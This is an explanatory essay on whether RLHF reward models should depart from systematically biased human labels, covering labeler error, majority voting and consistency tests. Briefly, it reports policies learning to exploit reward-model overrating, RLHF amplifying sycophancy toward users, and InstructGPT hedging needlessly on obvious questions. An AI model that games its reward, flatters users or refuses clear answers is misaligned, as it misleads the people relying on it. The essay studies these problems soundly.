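# Should a reward model learn to overrule systematic errors by its labelers?

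## How a reward model learns from labelers, and what it means to overrule them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Companies that build chatbots use it for qualities such as helpfulness, tone and safety, which are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognize. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So developers hire people, called labelers, to judge AI answers, and collect their choices in bulk. A separate reward model learns to imitate those choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

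Labelers misread and get tired. They also share preferences that may have little to do with quality, such as for long answers or answers that agree with the user. A reward model that faithfully imitates their choices will imitate their mistakes too. If it departs from their choices, it might correct those mistakes or introduce new ones.

### From a comparison to a policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a procedure whose outline is now standard. A labeler reads a post and two summaries of it and records which summary is better. Each record is a pairwise label, and the team released about 65,000 of them. To build the reward model, they took a language model, added a component that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the chosen summary in each pair tended to get the higher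 number. Then they trained the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to produce text that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because otherwise it can learn to write text that the reward model overrates.

Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation. But this test relied on labelers' judgments, as the training had. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had already warned that such a test proves only that the policy fits the labelers, and "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

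A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt. The probability that a labeler prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters: add 10 to every score and all the predictions stay where they were. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing the average, over all labels, of

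$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that 73 in 100 labelers will choose A. If the next labeler chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by almost three times as much. Over many labels on this pair, these changes cancel out once the predicted share matches the actual share. If 70 in 100 labelers choose A, the gap settles at $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. If only 40 in 100 choose A, it settles at about −0.41, and B scores higher even if A is the better answer, because the loss depends only on the scores and the labelers' choices.

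In practice, many pairs get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually did this so they could cover more pairs. The averaging then happens across pairs rather than within each one. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and training sets the weights from all the pairs at once. Labels on hundreds of similar pairs counter a slip on one pair. But if labelers lean toward some feature, such as length, there is no contrary evidence to correct this, and the leaning becomes part of the weight on that feature. Direct preference optimization, a newer method that skips the separate reward model, fits the same formula to the same labels, so it has the same problem.

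### Random error, systematic bias and genuine disagreement

A user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer says Canberra, the other says Sydney, and a tired labeler clicks on Sydney. This is random error, which is unrelated to any feature of the answers and so averages out over many labels. Reward models tolerate a lot of it. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and that low-confidence labels were still worth keeping.

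Standard practice treats most disagreement between labelers as error of this sort. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept this as a reasonable approximation when labelers understand the question the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet those conditions, but value-laden comparisons often don't.

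Systematic bias is error that goes in the same direction whenever some feature is present. For example, labelers might keep choosing an answer that politely agrees with a user's false belief about vaccines over one that corrects it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a re-evaluation of comparisons in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It includes similar cases, where the original label marks a verbose or misleading answer as better than an accurate one, or a flattering answer as better than an objective one. When most labelers share a bias, checking whether they agree won't reveal it.

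Expertise doesn't guarantee good labels. For *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 26,804 pairwise labels from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Surface features (length, plus the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness) explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the harmlessness and accuracy scores did. Because clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer, this is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. But it does show that an expert's overall preference can be a poor proxy for what the developer wanted the expert to judge.

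Even a small bias in the labels changes a reward model's scores. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that if a bias moves the share of labels favoring one answer from 50% to 53%, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores moves from zero to about 0.12. They study the effect of stressful working conditions on labelers, which remains a hypothesis, but the calculation holds for a bias from any source. Training a policy on such scores can then amplify the bias, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for answers that agree with the user.

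Labelers sometimes disagree because they value different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of two chatbot answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Labelers split, and it would be odd to call either side mistaken. The researchers examined two datasets with several labelers per pair and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples they checked by hand, verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements. Errors in the answers, which labelers can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Reward models trained in the usual way still favored one answer on the divided pairs about as firmly as on pairs where everybody agreed.

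Some disagreements fit none of these descriptions well. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so the labelers are in effect answering different questions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of disagreement, which include unclear tasks and ambiguous text as well as differences between labelers. It also marks which kinds of variation are systematic, because a model can learn those.

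A preference for longer answers is hard to classify as an error. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labels favor long answers overall, but also find that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Choosing the longer answer could reflect a bias on one prompt and a real preference on the next, and the label would be the same in both cases.

### What more labelers cure, and what they worsen

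The obvious remedy for unreliable labelers is to use more labelers. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785 for a group voting between two options, one of them correct. If the voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and the majority of a huge group is almost certain to be right. With three voters, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, where the first term is the probability that all three are right and the second is the probability that exactly two are. The formula for larger groups is a longer sum of the same kind.

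Suppose that labelers judge separately, and that each is right 70% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 40% of the time on pairs where they share a bias, such as one toward the flattering answer.

| Labelers voting | Majority right, ordinary pairs | Majority right, pairs with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Taking a majority vote nearly eliminates random error, but it makes a shared error close to certain when the typical labeler is wrong more than half the time. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found that voting can reduce or increase errors, using data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. People tend to miss things that are rare. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed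 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and the miss rate of a majority vote rose as the group grew from one to seven. In conditions where the average student erred less than half the time, bigger groups made fewer errors, even though the rarity or abundance of cancerous cells biased everyone's judgment in the same direction. A shared bias therefore misleads the majority on a given pair only when it is strong enough to make the typical labeler wrong about that pair.

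A developer watching overall accuracy could easily miss this. Suppose 80% of the pairs are ordinary and 20% carry the bias. A single labeler is right 64% of the time, a majority of 5 about 73%, and a majority of 25 about 82%. Overall accuracy rises even though accuracy on the biased pairs falls. Overall accuracy never gets far above 80%, and it falls back toward 80% as the number of labelers grows without limit. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann derive a similar ceiling more generally. Voters who are right on most questions can still be wrong together when the evidence misleads them all, so even a very large group is not certain to be right.

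Assuming that labelers err independently is also generous. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 labelers sit in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have an illustrative correlation of just 0.1, the 1,000 are worth about 48 independent labelers. In the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, whereas the formula predicts 81% for three independent labelers. Shared errors might explain some of the shortfall, but so might differences in difficulty between pairs of summaries. The researchers were also an unreliable standard of truth, since they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

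This arithmetic applies only if one answer is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the old objection that some questions have no correct answer, only preferences. On the necklace prompt, a 60–40 split does not mean that 40% of the labelers erred, and adding labelers only makes our estimate of the split more precise.

### Three things called overruling

Overruling labels means training or using a reward model so that it scores the answer labelers rejected above the one they chose. People use the word for acts with very different requirements.

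The mildest form of overruling is averaging away a stray label. If nine labelers choose Canberra as Australia's capital and one chooses Sydney, the reward model scores Canberra higher. Every reward model does this without being specially designed to, and hardly anyone objects, because the other labels give a reason to set the stray one aside.

Siding with some labelers against others is a more serious matter. Suppose eight members of the public prefer a confident medical answer, two doctors prefer a cautious one, and the developer gives the doctors enough weight that their preference wins. The verdict still comes from labelers, so the argument is about whose judgment should count. Liu and colleagues treat this as a question to settle before fitting the reward model, which could estimate an average preference, a particular group's preference, or each person's own.

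The dispute is over whether a reward model should depart from what nearly all its labelers said. If 24 of 25 labelers choose the flattering answer and the reward model scores the honest one higher, the vote count can't justify the higher score, so something else has to. Elhassan and colleagues used the clinicians' own scores. When a clinician chose one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, they reversed the label before fitting a new ranking. Most datasets have no second judgment like this, so the justification may have to come from the reward model's own standard for a good answer, including whatever values that standard contains.

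In the table, a majority of 25 labelers is right on 15% of the biased pairs, so flipping its verdict would make it right on 85% of them. Flipping its verdict on ordinary pairs would lower accuracy from 98% to 2%. With these figures, flipping every suspect verdict raises accuracy only if more than about 58% of the suspect pairs are actually biased.

The developer can accept the errors that labelers share or risk the reward model's own errors. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an early formal version of this choice in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, where a robot receives orders from a fallible human. They proved that a robot that acts on what it infers the human wants can do better than one that follows every order, provided its model of the human is right. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about could do worse than a blindly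 obedient one. They advised that such systems should, for now, err on the side of obedience. The simulated human made only random mistakes, which averaging already handles. To do better by disobeying a human with a consistent bias, the robot would also need a correct model of that bias.

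## First decide what the labels stand for

Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. If labelers keep choosing flattering answers, that is a bias when the developer wants to know which answers are accurate, but useful information when the developer wants to know which answers people enjoy. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) criticizes developers for rarely making clear which they want, and sets out three accounts of why a labeler's judgment should count.

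### Three reasons to listen to a labeler

In the simplest account, which Coyne calls "extension", labelers stand in for the designers, who know what they want but have no time to judge every pair themselves. The labeler's job is to choose as the designers would. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired about 40 contractors, partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne thinks that if a labeler hired on this basis picks an answer the designers dislike, the designers have no reason not to overrule that choice.

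On the evidence account, labelers know something the designers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. They might know a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or their answers might show what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. A reference book can outweigh any number of labelers on a dose. On offensiveness, though, labelers are more like poll respondents. Their answers can mislead because the wrong people answered or the question was confusing, but there is little else to correct.

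On the authority account, labelers' judgments count because of who the labelers are, regardless of what they know. Coyne likens a representative group of labelers to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks they are mistaken. This authority has limits, since a ruling on what is harmful must still be a reasonable view of harm. Within those limits, the developer's belief that the labelers are wrong does not justify overruling them.

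Coyne gives the rules for recruiting, checking and combining in this table, and the limits on overruling follow from them.

| Labels stand for | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | How to combine them | When to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | People who choose as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | One verdict per pair | Whenever the designers disagree |
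| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between labelers | Usually one verdict per pair | When better evidence points the other way |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement, which nobody should expect | Keep the percentages | Only to fix the sample or the question |
| The public's authority | A random or representative group | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | By a fair rule, with majority vote the default | Only if the process failed or the ruling is unreasonable |

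Some combinations are self-defeating. If a company recruits labelers to represent the public, then drops those who disagree with its designers, it removes the independence that gave the labelers their authority. If it also advertises the public's involvement, it can shift blame for bad answers onto people who never had control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". Other combinations make sense. For example, designers who only want labelers to get the facts right should recruit people who know the facts.

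### A longer answer that adds nothing

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives the time in a sentence, and the other gives the same time but restates it over three paragraphs. Seventy percent of labelers choose the longer one.

On the extension account, the designers can settle this by saying what they want. If they want short answers, the labelers imitated them badly and the reward model should prefer the short one. Coyne would allow this, because style has no objectively correct answer and a company has something like a property right in how its product talks. But designers often want whatever users want, and then it is again up to the labelers to settle the question.

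If the labels are evidence of a fact, it matters which fact. The question "Which answer contains more information?" has a checkable answer, and labelers who picked a longer answer that didn't contain more were wrong. The case for calling the preference for longer answers a bias is strongest here, because the labelers mistook length for content. But a label for "better" doesn't show whether the labeler made this mistake.

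The 70% counts as evidence of what users like unless the developer can show that labelers are a poor guide to users. They might be, since Ouyang and colleagues note that their labelers couldn't see the contexts in which people would read an answer. Someone who is cooking, for example, may want a one-line answer. The developer could ask users what they prefer, but it should expect them to differ, since Zhang and colleagues found so much disagreement about verbosity.

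If the labelers have authority, a 70% preference for the longer answer settles the matter. We can argue to them that the longer answer adds nothing, but that doesn't justify ignoring their preference. Coyne, however, wouldn't give labelers authority over style.

It helps to ask people for their reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rate criteria for a good answer to particular prompts and add their own. For a prompt asking whether universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria they favored included statistics, historical examples, arguments on both sides and a brief account of where the idea came from. The researchers observe that an answer meeting every criterion could be far too long. Even if each request for detail is sincere, a reward model that adds them all up could favor an answer longer than any one person wanted.

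### Different questions in one dataset

Now suppose the same dataset includes a question about a child's dose of a painkiller. One answer confidently gives the wrong dose, the other gives the right dose with a caution, and 24 of 25 labelers choose the wrong answer. Coyne treats the correct dose as a matter of fact and the labels as evidence about it, and a published dosing guide is much better evidence than the choices of 24 people who didn't look it up. The reward model should therefore prefer the correct answer. Coyne adds that designers have no special knowledge of dosage either, so they have to base the correction on the guide or a pharmacist's advice.

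In the next prompt, a user has discovered that their brother cheats on his taxes and asks whether to report him. Of 25 labelers, 15 prefer the answer favoring loyalty to the one favoring reporting. Coyne holds that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, labels can't serve as evidence of the right answer. The developer can openly apply its own view or defer to a representative group, but it can't claim to be correcting an error.

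Someone who believes in moral facts will object that one of the answers is right, whatever the labelers think. Even if so, the developer would need better evidence than the labelers have about which answer is right, and there is no reference on loyalty to brothers comparable to a dosing guide. The objection is stronger for questions about harm, because some people plainly know more than others about what a given answer would do to them.

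A single prompt can also raise more than one question. Coyne asks whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, and treats this as a question of authority. Coyne grants that there is a fact of the matter, but says that declining to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This seems right about whether to decline, but wrong if it extends to who won. Representatives of the public could reasonably decide whether a chatbot discusses elections, but they couldn't change the result. So if labelers preferred an answer naming the wrong winner, the developer could overrule them, just as it would on the dose.

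Coyne therefore mainly advises splitting labeling by dimension. Helpfulness alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each could have its own question, labelers and rule for combining answers. A developer could then correct judgments about doses without changing judgments about brothers, which is hard to do when labelers record only which of two responses is better.

Splitting the overall label into separate ones costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh brevity against correctness. Coyne concedes that this needs a separate account of whether the weights should come from the designers, from evidence or from the public. A single overall label doesn't avoid the problem, because each labeler then applies private weights that nobody can inspect.

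### Who decides that a label is an error?

Designers often overrule labelers before collecting any labels, by writing guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much difference guidelines make. They asked 60 people, in three groups of 20, to mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group relied on personal feelings, one applied detailed guidelines, and one had only a short definition of hate speech.

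| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feelings | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines led people to put aside much of their own view, but the short definition did not. Röttger and colleagues think a developer can legitimately ask for personal views or write guidelines, as long as the choice is deliberate. Guidelines make it easier to tell an error from a difference in belief, and outsiders can read and dispute them. Outsiders can't do that when a reward model departs from its labels for reasons nobody wrote down.

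Guidelines can also cause the bias. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. The resulting model sometimes hedged even when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that labelers had favored hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference. If so, the labelers roughly followed their instructions, and it makes sense to rewrite the instructions before treating the labels as errors.

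No set of guidelines covers every case, and the labeler has to judge the rest. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare labelers to judges, who also have to apply broad principles that conflict or give no answer. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favored. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs, where they think a labeler has to use discretion. When at least one principle favored an answer and none favored the other, they call a label that prefers the other answer arbitrary. By this measure, human labels were arbitrary in 28.9% of such cases in an Anthropic dataset and 14.4% in a Peking University dataset.

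Those figures are weaker grounds for overruling the labelers than they appear, because nobody had asked the labelers to apply these 21 principles, and GPT-4o determined what the principles implied. When GPT-4o also acted as a labeler and chose the better answer overall, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time on either dataset. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 9.3% and 6.9% of the time. Part of what the measure counts as arbitrary is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o. A developer who flipped all those labels would be replacing the labelers' discretion with GPT-4o's.

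### Can paid labelers have authority?

Labelers are contractors whom a company selects, instructs and can dismiss, so they don't look much like legislators. Coyne agrees that a lone labeler has no authority. A group might acquire it if the company chooses its members at random or makes them representative of the population, and consents to follow their decisions. Coyne answers the objection that labelers report to the company that hires them by comparing them to independent agencies, which governments set up and then leave alone. The comparison holds only if the company also leaves the labelers alone, and its consent means little if the company can withdraw it after seeing their decision.

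Few existing labelers would qualify. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an effort by OpenAI that came closer than most. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to value-laden prompts, then compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, deferred some, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility".

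In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the public's judgments as evidence and kept the final decision for itself. It had a fair reason, because participants judged one prompt at a time without considering wider risks such as mass political persuasion. But OpenAI acknowledges that a largely automated process may not confer enough legitimacy, and that it never checked its final proposals with the participants. Explaining the wider risks to them and asking again would have shown whether they had overlooked those risks or simply disagreed with OpenAI.

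A developer may use evidence about a community's opinion to measure that opinion better, for instance by giving more weight to groups that the sample missed, but not to correct the community. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score on the crowd's criteria "is not always better", because those criteria may conflict with principles such as intellectual freedom or safety. A company can act on such principles against public opinion, but it is then relying on its own judgment and should say so. One advantage, according to Coyne, is that somebody is clearly responsible for any harm. The disadvantage is that a few designers decide for everyone.

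### Should the disagreement stay in the data?

Majority voting also overrules people, namely the labelers in the minority. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that requires its operator to choose whom to overrule. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five labelers, to predict how each of the 17,280 labelers would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a 12-seat jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

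The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the designs. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. The changes tended to fall on comments that already divided labelers. Two labelers picked at random disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This is a strong argument against treating the standard method as neutral, because it also had an implicit jury, which was 74% white and which nobody had deliberately chosen.

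The jurors never see the comment, though. The model predicts their votes, so if it misjudges most jurors in the same way, drawing more juries won't help. Gordon and colleagues also admit that whoever picks the jury could exclude a relevant group or include racists, so they want companies to publish their juries and let people challenge them.

Coyne cites jury learning as an example of authority, but it fits slightly awkwardly. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share of the original data, and many deliberately favored the groups targeted by the sample comments, so the juries weren't obviously representative of the public. A better defense of these juries may be that people who face harassment know more about it, which would make their labels evidence.

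Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that differences between labelers are worth preserving for their own sake, as a record of what people value. They exclude plain errors such as misclicks and misread instructions, but on this view anyone who wants to discard a minority label has to show that it is an error. They want developers to recruit labelers as carefully as good survey researchers recruit respondents, and to release every individual label. When a system has to reach one decision, they point to courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish the dissents. A reward model could likewise favor one answer while the developer keeps a record of the split. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, and these were better than standard reward models at identifying the pairs people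 disagree on.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some labels reflect no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often just to be cooperative. One labeler scored the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and those scores contain no minority view to protect. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight such labels, and fix the task where labelers misunderstood it. They would use methods that preserve disagreement only for preferences that stay consistent when the labeler sees the same question again.

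This is convincing for greetings but less so for moral questions, where a labeler may waver because both answers have merit. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. In one dataset they examined, the more consistent labelers also rated content as more harmful, so dropping those who waver would make the reward model stricter. Xu and colleagues concede that telling error from real variation is still difficult in practice. With only one label per pair, a developer can't separate the two.

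## Test whether the errors are random or systematic

A developer has to collect some labels again under changed conditions, or compare them with something more reliable, to distinguish a slip, a bias and a real preference. The right test depends on the suspected error. For example, asking the same labeler twice can expose carelessness, but it won't expose a bias toward longer answers, because someone who always picks the longer answer will do so both times.

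### Ask the same labeler again

The simplest test is to show labelers pairs they have already judged, after enough time or other work for them to forget their choices. The score is the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer both times. Someone clicking at random would score about 50%.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same chatbot answers again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in just 17 of 29 cases. Suppose each person has a usual favorite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$. The two picks then match with probability

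$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $q$ is 0.8. On that reading, one pick in five goes against the person's own usual preference. This is only a rough guide, because participants could also answer "about the same".

Giving labelers some items twice can expose careless labelers and pairs on which people have no settled view. It can't expose a bias that a labeler applies every time, or a difference in interpretation, since a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per labeler. That is enough to spot someone clicking at random, but too few for fine distinctions. If a labeler gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error on that 80%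 is about 18 percentage points either way.

### Repeats hidden in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

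These percentages probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and a person may have good reason to score different answers differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix analysis of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% were inconsistent.

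Another problem with the PluriHarms figure is that it comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought the two prompts in four of these pairs deserved different scores. One pair, for instance, consisted of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details the school keeps on its students. A labeler who scored the more intrusive question at least 15 points higher still counts toward the 35.7%. By the paper's classification of these four pairs, roughly 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" judgments were large gaps in the direction the researchers considered correct.

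Better evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They include the greeting that one labeler scored 10, 50 and 100. Another labeler gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference. They attributed 14 to judgments that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and four to confusion about the task. In one of those four, the chatbot had only repeated the prompt, and the labeler scored it 47 one time and 1 another. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

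The researchers report that all the inconsistent scores for greetings and similar small talk fell into the "no preference" group. But they had used the type of content to help sort the cases, so this result partly follows from their method. They also selected only cases with a large gap, so we can't use the 44 cases to estimate how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats.

### Change the wording

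In a rewording test, labelers make the same judgment again with the question worded differently, so the new wording must not change what is being asked. Asking whether an answer is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a criterion, so a different label wouldn't show that either label was wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues treated three of the PluriHarms pairs as equivalent requests in different words.

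| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Labelers whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two rows have similar shares of inconsistent labelers but need different remedies. On the app, more than a fifth of labelers changed their score by over 30 points, but the average barely moved because their changes mostly canceled out, so more labelers would help. On the reactor, the average fell by almost 15 points, which adding labelers would not fix.

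The reactor result is less clearly an error. The first prompt asked how to override the controls while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which sounds a little more like an engineering goal. The researchers considered the two requests identical, but they acknowledge that a single researcher made these judgments and that others could disagree.

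The layout of the labeling form can have similar effects. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which labelers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. Varying the wording or the form reveals these effects, but a preference for long answers could persist in every version.

### Are consistent labelers stricter?

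The most striking result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that inconsistency seems to lean in one direction. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated for each labeler and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the labeler's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the labeler's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the labeler's scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Labelers with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than labelers with above-median ratios. The correlation between a labeler's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the more inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

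People who rate everything as very harmful might look consistent only because their ratings have little room to vary. Someone who rates every prompt between 95 and 100 has a low variance both within each theme and overall, so the ratio of the two corrects for the simplest version of this ceiling effect.

A ceiling can still matter if it affects only the harmful prompts. Suppose two labelers score five harmless prompts and five about weapons, and both give every harmless prompt a 5. On the weapons prompts, the strict labeler gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient one gives 30, 40, 55, 60 and 65. Apart from the ties at 100, they put the prompts in the same order. But the strict labeler's ratio is about 0.01 and the lenient one's is about 0.3, because the strict labeler can't score above 100. Judged by the ratio, the lenient labeler would seem far less consistent, even though neither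 has given contradictory scores.

The table above partly supports this explanation. On the Goldman Sachs prompts, where scores are near the bottom of the scale, only 5% of labelers had large gaps. The reactor prompts scored much higher and still produced many large gaps, but their averages of 65 and 80 are too far from 100 to test for a ceiling. Exact repeats of moderately harmful prompts would be a better test. They would also avoid a more basic problem with the ratio. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful labeler should score them differently.

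The 18.6% figure also needs caution, and the evidence behind it is too weak to justify dropping half the labelers. The researchers repeatedly drew five labelers at random and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not explain how it gets from these counts to 18.6%, and it offers no comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would also change some close verdicts. It also does not show that the new verdicts are more accurate. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting labelers in this way would produce a better reward model.

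Screening labelers in advance would not help much either. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers checked explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. The ratio varied more between themes than between labelers, so a developer with a limited budget should spread the repeats across themes.

### Swap the order of the answers

Labelers may favor whichever answer they see first. If the developer randomizes the order, this preference helps each answer about equally often and only adds random error. If one model's answers always appear first, it becomes a systematic bias toward that model.

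To test whether the order of the responses affects labelers' choices, the developer shows them the same pair in both orders. Some labelers would change their minds anyway, so the developer also repeats pairs in the same order for comparison. If labelers repeat their choice on 80% of pairs in the same order but only 70% in reverse order, the order accounts for the ten-point difference.

Answer order seems to have a small effect on human labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. Labelers with opposite leanings could still average out to 50%, which is a reason to calculate the effect for each person.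 Swapping the order can't detect a preference for anything that moves with the answer, such as its length or tone.

### Compare with trusted labels

Repeating comparisons, rewording them and swapping the order of the responses all test whether labelers are consistent. Comparing their choices with trusted labels tests whether they are right, and sorting the errors by a suspect feature shows whether labelers favor or penalize it.

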